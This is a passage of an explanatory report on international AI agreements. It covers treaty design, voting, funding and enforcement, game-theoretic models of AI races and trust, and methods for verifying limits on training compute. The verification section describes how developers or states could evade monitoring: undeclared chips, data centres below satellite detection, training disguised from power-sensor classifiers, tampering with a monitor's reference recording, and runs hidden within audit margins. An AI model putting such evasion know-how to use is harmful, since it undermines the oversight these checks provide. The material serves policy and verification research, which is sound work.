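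### Who runs it, who votes and who pays

A central inspectorate would apply the same standards everywhere, but its staff would see the most valuable secrets in the industry. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, to learn technological secrets. They would therefore have national regulators inspect companies and the international body inspect the regulators. This protects secrets better, but a government may be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion.

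The conditional treaty has a similar difficulty, because safety institutes may be able to run their most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, and the other members would have to accept the results. The proposal does not specify what happens when an American institute calls a model safe and another member's institute disagrees. The treaty would also have to include China, which does not belong to the existing network of institutes.

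Giving every state one vote would seem fair to most of the world, but the leading AI powers would probably not join. Trager and colleagues list three ways to give powerful states more influence: votes weighted by the size of their economies, permanent seats, or decisions by consensus. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the ten states currently most advanced in nuclear technology, so a state that catches up can gain a seat.

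The halt treaty gives all the important decisions to the United States and China, at least at first, and each has a veto. Either government can therefore block attempts to relax the limits, but also attempts to tighten them. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If algorithms kept improving despite the research ban, a deadlock would in effect relax the limits.

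Council members would also pay for the halt treaty's regular budget, so either the United States or China could deprive it of money. Dividing the cost among all members by national income would make the budget less dependent on those two countries. Fees from developers would grow with the industry, but they would give the inspectors a financial interest in the companies they inspect. The conditional treaty does not specify how it would be funded.

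### What countries would get in return

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, but they would still have to track chips or restrict trade. They could reasonably ask what they would gain beyond protection from models built elsewhere. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body spread safe AI technology and offer to monitor companies for governments that can't afford their own regulator. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives, although their treaty provides for neither. They also cite Claire Dennis and others, who suggest that leading states might share AI to win more of the world market.

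The halt treaty offers its members less. They may buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members generally may not buy them. Much of this benefit is access that countries already have and would lose by staying out of the agreement.

The form of the benefit matters as much as the amount. If a country uses a model over the internet, the supplier can cut it off for breaking the rules, which helps enforcement but leaves the country dependent on a foreign company or government. A country that receives the model's weights can run the model itself, but nobody can take the weights back later. Countries will tend to want the weights, even though internet access makes the agreement easier to enforce.

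### Breaches, amendments and exits

The conditional treaty requires each state to stop developers on its own territory but includes no penalty for a state that refuses. Under the certification scheme, a country that breaks the standards loses its certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Punishing a violator normally hurts the state that does it too, so each state hopes that another will act. A stricter version of the scheme would remove the temptation to leave punishment to others by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with a violator would risk its own certificate.

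Trager and colleagues support this approach with an analysis by Hoffman and others (2022), which found that treaties tied to trade or finance were much more likely to achieve their aims. They acknowledge that the stricter version could collapse if one very large market left. The scheme would therefore work least well against the United States and China, which have the largest markets and matter most.

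The halt treaty gives a state accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then require closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. The other members promise not to retaliate.

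The draft bases strikes on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. A state outside the treaty would not have agreed to its terms and might well answer a strike with force. The council would review each strike afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

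The agreement needs an amendment process that can keep up with the technology but is slow enough for states to know what they have signed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has never been amended. A common solution is to make the main text hard to change and let a technical body revise the details, as the halt treaty does for its thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft moratorium, would have its members review the threshold at least once a year. Other researchers think a threshold could need revision every couple of months.

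States could also begin with a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour this approach because it can start with whatever states are ready to accept. To keep the convention from remaining vague, they would specify at the outset which protocols states will negotiate and when.

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear weapons. To prevent something similar, the halt treaty requires a departing state to give a year's notice and, during that year, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The state could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work. These terms would reassure the members who stayed, but would give a government that might one day want to leave a strong reason never to join.

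### Lessons from physics, aviation and nuclear power

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for joint research. A shared AI laboratory could study risks that companies neglect, or build the most powerful models itself so that nobody has to race. Some proposals would allow only such a laboratory to train models above a certain threshold. But private companies already lead in AI. Trager and colleagues put US companies' investment in AI in 2022 at about $47 billion, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. A joint laboratory would be one more competitor unless the agreement also stopped companies from building the most powerful models. A laboratory that built a dangerous model would also have to guard it from some of the states that paid for it, whereas CERN can share its findings freely. A laboratory confined to safety research would avoid most of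 these problems, but it would not restrict anyone else's AI development.

Civil aviation ties market access to common standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. It can't ground an aircraft, but the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short of the standards, and China and the EU have related rules. Worldwide accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states agreed to create the organisation, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of this improvement, but the system did not prevent safe growth.

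Aviation regulation is the closest precedent for the certification scheme, but AI differs from aviation in ways that weaken the comparison. Officials can inspect an aircraft when it lands, but software can cross a border undetected and be built into another product. Regulators have learned what makes flying safe from decades of crash investigations, and they have no comparable record for AI. The great powers all want safe aircraft, while their interests in AI diverge. Losing access to foreign markets is also a weak threat to a military programme or to a developer that keeps its best model for its own use.

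Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, which shows that nearly every state can accept such a bargain. It is also unequal, because it recognises five states as nuclear powers and directs its inspections at the others. Inspections under an AI agreement would have to focus on the countries leading in AI, because frontier models are trained there.

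AI models are also harder to track than nuclear fuel. Inspectors can count and seal fuel, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original behind. The same model may also help one person design a medicine and another design a weapon, so a treaty can't easily share the peaceful uses while withholding the dangerous ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is still widely regarded as a success even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, an AI agreement would have to prevent even one such failure.

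### Would it concentrate power?

A body that can stop anyone from training a powerful model would have a lot of power itself. It would know where the world's AI chips were and how they were being used, and under the halt treaty governments would also monitor researchers. An authoritarian government could use the same information against its critics or competitors.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think it would be worse if a company built a superintelligence that it could control, because between one and ten people might then command the most powerful technology in history with little public oversight. The agreement would prevent that and allow time to create better institutions. They also suggest narrow legal powers, control by several states, and openness about how officials use the powers.

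This is a good answer to people who prefer an unregulated race, but not to those who prefer a milder agreement. Trager and colleagues divide power much more widely, among national regulators, a body that certifies them, and governments that control their own trade. The drawback is that no one in their scheme could halt a determined great power.

Another fear is that an agreement would freeze the lead of the countries now ahead. Under the halt treaty, the United States would lose its technological lead, as its drafters acknowledge. But developers could keep running models they had already trained above the limit, while newcomers could not train equivalents. Between 50 and 100 such models existed by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of them, which narrows the gap, but the best usually remain with their developers. The United States and China could also jointly amend the treaty without the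 other members' approval.

The draft lets the council admit more states only if the existing members agree. Allocating seats by technical progress, as on the IAEA's board, would be fairer in most agreements, but it would make little difference here, because a country could hardly overtake the leaders while the treaty banned frontier training. The conditional treaty would make it easier to catch up, since any developer that satisfies the institutes may continue. But established companies could afford the audits more easily, and countries without an institute would depend on another country's. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal for regional institutes that would give those countries a share in the testing.

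## When is it rational for rivals to trust each other?

No court could make the United States or China keep an agreement on AI, so each would keep it only while that looked better than breaking it. That comparison depends on how likely the other side is to cheat and how much its cheating would hurt. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can quantify the comparison.

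### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure, a problem that can trap even states that want only to be safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could attack German trade and colonies. The British complained that Germany's new fleet was aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right but often overlooked how their own fleet appeared to the Germans.

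Frightened governments can also fail to notice that restraint is possible. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it built alone, suffer if Russia built alone, and only waste money if both did, so the memorandum favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned that neither side might build.

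Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them.

### How much confidence does restraint need?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer joint restraint to joint racing. In an assurance game, each side likes joint restraint best but fears being the only one to hold back. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable in an assurance game, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

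The following payoffs, chosen for illustration, describe an assurance game from one side's point of view:

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains. The expected payoffs are:

- Restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the other government holds back. This simplifies to *p* ≥ 2/3, so a government that sincerely wanted joint restraint would still be right to race if it put that probability at 60%.

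Suppose this side alone can detect racing in time with probability 0.8, for example by monitoring data centres. It can then race too and recover the payoff of 2. If it restrains and the other side races, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1.6(1 − *p*) = 1.6 + 2.4*p*, while racing is still worth 2 + *p*. Restraint pays when 1.4*p* ≥ 0.4, so the required *p* falls to about 0.29. A detector that works only half the time still lowers the required *p* to 0.5.

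Detection helps by limiting the damage from misplaced trust. Jervis thought fear of that damage was the main driver of the security dilemma. In a stag hunt, a hunter who will starve without food today may chase a rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait to see what they do.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Trust corresponds to *p*, and each of the others to one of the four payoffs. Cooperation is more likely when joint restraint is worth more, being exploited hurts less, and racing brings less, whether one side races or both. In the example, changing any one payoff by one point in the direction described lowers the required *p* from two thirds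 to one half. Negotiators who can't make a rival more trustworthy can therefore work on the payoffs instead.

### When cheating pays

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from holding back for every value of *p*. Reassurance fails in a single round, because even a side certain of the other's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back.

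Cooperation can become rational when the game is repeated. Let the discount factor *δ* be the value today of one point in the next round, and suppose each side responds to any cheating by racing forever.

- Permanent restraint is worth 4 + 4*δ* + 4*δ*² + … = 4/(1 − *δ*).
- Cheating now brings 5, followed by 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) shows that restraint is rational when 4 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + 2*δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/3. Here *δ* reflects both how much a government values next year's benefits relative to this year's and the chance that there will be a next round. Few governments value next year's benefits at less than a third of this year's, but even one that values them at 90% would need at least a 37% chance that the relationship continues.

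Fast detection has a similar effect to repetition. If each side can detect the other's racing with probability 0.8 and respond before the round ends, racing alone brings an expected payoff of only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, so joint restraint becomes stable again even in a single round.

A decisive lead in AI could remove the threat of retaliation. Suppose a side that cheats by racing alone for one round has a probability *q* of gaining an irreversible lead, which gives it a payoff of 5 in every later round. The discount factor needed to sustain cooperation then rises to 1/(3(1 − *q*)). It is 2/3 when *q* = 1/2, and once *q* reaches 2/3, no amount of patience is enough.

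Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as a repeated game that ends with a single event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their model, cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns from cautious development then matter more. This is a reason to negotiate early, since a government that thinks the final round has come has less to fear from retaliation.

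It is far from certain that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent lead. It would still have to turn a laboratory success into military or economic power, and a rival could still build its own AGI. A rival with nuclear weapons could also retaliate unless AI somehow disabled those weapons. So far, leads in AI have been short enough for others to keep competing. But governments' decisions depend on whether they believe the next lead will be decisive, and some people argue that it will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this view, quotes a writer who says "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

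A decisive lead also matters less if the winner might lose control of what it built. In that case, racing alone may be worth 3 after all, and the two sides need reassurance more than they need the threat of retaliation.

### Why numbers matter

If five developers each have a 90% chance of complying with an agreement, independently of one another, the chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To raise that to 90%, each developer would need about a 98% chance of complying.

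If each of five developers complies with probability 0.9, a developer deciding whether to restrain can expect the other four all to comply with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If a single racer is enough to leave the others with a payoff of 0, this is just below the two thirds required in the assurance game. At most four developers could therefore sustain restraint at this level of reliability. The detector from the earlier example, which lowered the requirement to 0.29, would raise that limit to twelve.

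This result depends on the assumption of independence. If the same law binds all five, they may all comply or all break it together, and the chance of full compliance could stay close to 0.9. This is a reason to prefer an agreement between two governments, each able to control its own companies, to a promise among many firms.

The number of competitors can also affect how each one behaves. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

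### Building trust from a low start

Two governments that begin with *p* at 0.4 should both race, even if both would prefer not to. To avoid a race, at least one has to give the other a reason to raise its estimate of *p*. Promises are poor evidence, since a government that planned to cheat would make the same ones as a government that didn't.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2000 that costly signals can build trust between rivals. A signal is informative if a trustworthy government would take the risk of sending it and an untrustworthy one usually wouldn't. Suppose every trustworthy government would take some step but only one in four untrustworthy ones would. A rival that had put the probability that the government is trustworthy at 0.4 should, after seeing the step, raise it to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 0.73, which is enough for restraint. If every untrustworthy government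 would take the step too, the estimate stays at 0.4.

Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without demanding anything in return. An AI equivalent might be to leave a large data centre idle for a month while foreign inspectors watched. A government bent on racing would lose more by doing this than one that already meant to slow down. It is hard to find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be believed but is not too dangerous to send. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that such signals can work. Yoder and Haynes (2020) noted that there was little empirical research on how states reassure each other.

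The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that a state should start with conciliatory steps too small to endanger it. It would announce each step beforehand, invite the other side to respond and carry out the step on schedule either way. If the rival reciprocated, the next step could be larger, and if the rival took advantage, the state could still resist. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963 when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. A partial test ban followed within two months, but the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to hold talks, so the ban can't be attributed to his announcement alone.

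Rivals who cooperate need a rule for responding to cheating. In computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod described in 1984, the most successful program in a repeated prisoner's dilemma was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs above, it sustains restraint at the same discount factor as permanent retaliation, 1/3, and it allows a cheat to return to the agreement. Permanent retaliation is dangerous when detection is imperfect. If each round carries a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one within twenty rounds, which would end an agreement nobody had broken. After a mistake, two players using tit for tat may keep punishing each other in turn, so some versions occasionally forgive.

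### What models of AI races add

Wagner (1983) argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Models of AI races partly address this objection by adding leads, delays and accidents.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which teams can neglect safety to finish first. More teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. Whether transparency helps seems to depend on what they learn. In a close race, a team that knows its rivals' progress may be tempted to neglect safety, but teams also need to know when a rival has broken a promise if they are to respond.

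*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. For two equally capable states competing for a winner-takes-all prize with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if they judge the harm from losing control to be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. In between, they are in an assurance game, where each does better to pause only if it can trust the other to pause too. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8 times.

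When one side is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard gambles on catching up. Reassurance from the leader does not solve this problem, because the laggard isn't racing out of fear of being exploited. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents knowledge sharing as a way to prevent dangerous technology races. Sharing could give a laggard some of what it hoped to win by racing, though it would also narrow the lead that made the leader feel safe enough to pause.

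The heads of two leading developers have described something close to an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Neither answer committed his company to anything. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with this exchange and ask what would make such firms stop. In their model, stopping is permanent, firms learn of a rival's stop after a delay, and each fears that the other may be a type that never stops. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both stable, and with high trust, endless racing between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. At moderate levels of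 trust, faster detection can do harm because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the leader's technology gets ahead of it. When the risk is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable. A firm may therefore lose by slowing down, but in one example, a leader that lets a racing rival catch up before racing again loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits. This somewhat supports Osgood's advice to test a rival with limited steps. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival can respond.

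### If they disagree about the danger

These models usually assume that the two sides agree on how dangerous racing is. Abraham and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and their model can be used to test how much it matters. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A cautious country facing a racer has a probability *x* of finishing first, which is less than one half. If either country races, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Racing brings an expected advantage of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Under these payoffs, caution is rational for a country when *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival being cautious, is at least this advantage divided by *c*.

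If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the advantage is 2. For caution to be rational, a government that puts the cost at 10 needs only a 20% chance that its rival will be cautious too. One that puts the cost at 3 needs a 67% chance, and one that puts it at 1 will race however much it trusts its rival. Two governments with identical evidence about each other's behaviour could therefore reach opposite decisions.

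Verification might still restrain the third government if its rival could detect racing and respond quickly, because it would lose the advantage of racing alone and it prefers joint caution to joint racing. But a government may think the danger so small, and the benefits of fast progress so large, that it prefers joint racing. Even perfect proof of its rival's restraint would not change its mind, and a rival that saw this would have every reason to race as well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms, too, cannot sustain restraint when the risk is low enough, however quickly they detect racing.

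Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of safety institutes. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls mostly concern Americans, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Declarations also don't show what a government would give up to reduce the danger. When the United States rejected new global governance at the Security Council in September 2026, it may have thought the risk was low, but it may also have distrusted China or the UN.

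Where governments genuinely disagree about the danger, joint tests and shared incident reports may do more good than inspectors, because they could change a sceptical government's mind. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation, but a government has to recognise those risks before they affect its choices. Trade penalties or shared benefits could also persuade a sceptical government to hold back, but its rivals would then have reason to expect it to race if it ever found a way to do without the trade or the benefits.

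## How could states check that others keep an AI agreement?

Governments find restraint easier when they expect to catch cheating early. In AI, their ability to do so depends largely on the size of the violation. A large training run leaves much more evidence than a small one because it needs thousands of chips, a building to house them and as much electricity as a town.

### What an inspector has to find

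A training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second if the developer gets 40% of its rated speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, that comes to about 3.46 × 10^21 operations per chip, and 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) is about 29,000.

Newer chips shrink the site. Nvidia's B200, in wide use in 2026, has a rated speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same precision. At 40% use, about 12,900 of them could do the same work. The saving in electricity is smaller, because a B200 can draw 1,000 watts and an H100 only 700. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power needs of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), which gives the following rough figures for a run lasting 100 days:

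| Size of run | H100s | Power | B200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 12,900 | 18 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 1,290 | 1.8 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 130 | 0.2 MW |

The bottom row shows the limit in the halt treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors enforcing it would be looking for something roughly a hundredth the size of the site in the top row.

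Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: bringing new chips under monitoring as factories make them, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that monitored chips do only what the agreement allows. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by task and found that most concern chips already under monitoring. But as violations get smaller, the search for hidden chips fails first.

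### Finding the chips

A chip register would record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and follow it through packaging, sale and installation. This is feasible because so few firms are involved. TSMC makes nearly all the chips, three companies produce the high-speed memory they need, and one, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The register would reveal who bought what, which is commercially sensitive, but nothing about anyone's models. China also makes its own AI chips, so keeping the register would require access to Chinese factories.

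A new register would also miss chips that are already unaccounted for. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about fifteen times the number of H100s in the example.

A delay-based check can help confirm where a chip is, though not what it is doing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new to export control but not invasive, and suggests that experience with it could later serve international agreements.

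States would have to find undeclared data centres from outside. Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission, and a 10 MW data centre needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel. Electricity records have a similar limit and require the utility's cooperation. A steady 10 MW load stands out, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have one too. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better, but they don't think anyone can rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

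Public records already give a partial count. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If these were all H100s and one government had them, it could carry out more than thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. That is very unlikely, but other methods would have to cover the chips that a register introduced today would miss.

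### Seeing what the chips do

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, examine the wiring and confirm that machines are switched off. This requires no new technology, but the host government must be willing to let foreigners in. The START I nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how each side kept inspectors around the clock at some of the other's sites to check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

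An inspector can't tell by looking at a running server whether it is training a new model or running a finished one, which is called inference. A complete halt is therefore much easier to verify than a limit, since inspectors can cut the power and make sure it stays off. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes two less drastic aims. Inspectors could check that chips do only inference, which would support a pause on training, or that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but allows some training to continue.

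Sensors outside the chip may be able to tell training from inference. Network taps copy the data passing between chips, and power sensors record how much current each chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned to recognize permitted work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

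This result is impressive for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate a site with 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them at once, which a large training run should cause. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it, but found that an operator who interfered with the original recording of permitted work could blind the monitor without any outward sign, so inspectors would need to control that recording.

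Kimpson summarises two earlier tests from 2026, in which researchers trained programs on labelled examples of both kinds of work. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari 98%, but detection fell below 50% for some disguises that were not in the training examples. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98% with a second test.

### Re-running the training

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was one of the first detailed designs for checking training itself. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would later check that the recorded steps produce the snapshots. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor chip sales, so that nobody could avoid the system by collecting untracked chips. The design was theoretical, but much later work builds on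 it.

Inspectors can check a run by repeating only a small sample of it. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 5% of them. If repeating a false segment always exposes it, repeating 60 segments chosen at random gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one, and takes 0.6% of the original computation. If only 1% are false, inspectors need about 300 segments for the same confidence. In practice, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors must allow some margin. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

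Re-running can confirm only the work that a developer declares, so inspectors would also have to use sensors to estimate the site's total computing and check whether the declared work accounts for it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log what they use their compute for, and argue that strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%. A large enough company could still hide a frontier model within that margin. For a company with 500,000 H100s, 6% is 30,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

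Cryptography may eventually replace some of this work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each answer came from it. An inspector could use such proofs to confirm that a company is running the model that passed its safety tests, but not to detect a second model running elsewhere.

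### Asking people

A frontier project employs many people, and any of them might report a violation. Governments could protect and reward staff who do, and inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates both methods as relatively simple and says that whistleblower programmes are ready to implement. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows independently has a 0.2% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody will is 86% when 1,000 people know and 4% when 20 people know.

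National intelligence agencies can look for any kind of violation without needing an agreement that permits them to. But sharing their evidence with other governments may reveal how they got it, and those governments may suspect that a rival invented it.

The methods differ greatly in what they ask of the state under inspection and in how soon they could start:

| Layer | What it shows | How intrusive | How ready in late 2026 |
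|---|---|---|---|
| Production records and registers | Who should have which chips | Reveals sales | Possible with existing supply chains |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Little | Possible with existing technology |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Needs no access | In use, reliable above about 10 MW |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Needs utilities' help | Usable, but finds only candidates |
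| On-site inspection | Number of chips and whether they are on | Foreign staff on site | Could start once states agree |
| Network and power sensors | Training or inference | Devices beside the chips | Small prototypes |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared training is genuine | Needs code and data | Early pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Risky for staff | Could start soon, effect uncertain |
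| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Done without consent | In use, quality secret |

### Do the layers add up?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of this range. It covers ten methods, with historical precedents and possible ways around each, and groups them by whether a state can use them alone, needs access to the other state, or needs rules about the chips. This grouping helps negotiators see how much a government can learn before it has to ask for anything.

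*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers how to combine methods in more detail. Its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and tried to defeat each mechanism on paper. They identified six layers: security features built into chips, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Any one of these could in principle be enough to verify an agreement. The researchers treat satellite images as a supplement because they are less robust.

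Several weak layers of verification can be strong together. If six independent layers each have a 30% chance of catching a violation, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But a cheating state will choose the least monitored way to cheat, and layers reinforce each other only if they cover the same way of cheating. Five excellent sensors in a declared data centre don't help to find an undeclared one. Layers can also fail together, for instance if a government controls both the staff and the building.

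The 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford gives the most explicit timeline for verification. The researchers assumed difficult conditions, including fast algorithmic progress, training spread across many sites and sensitive military uses. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify by then.

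Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the chip to new features inside it. New chip features would take years to reach enough data centres, and a rival could hardly be sure that nothing was hidden in them. External devices can be simpler, and the two sides could inspect them or even build them together, perhaps after only several months of focused work.

So far, such work has produced pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a system that re-runs declared work on a single rack of H200 chips. A start-up, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes both the failures and the successes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, as raw evidence for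 later checks. SiliconANGLE reported that the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement said the tools for a deliberate slowdown were not yet available and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

Money alone may not speed up this research very much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some of the work has to happen in sequence and should therefore begin early. It would also help if both sides took part from the start. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, called for research on verification that both countries could trust and found that the available methods vary in maturity.

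### Checking without giving away secrets

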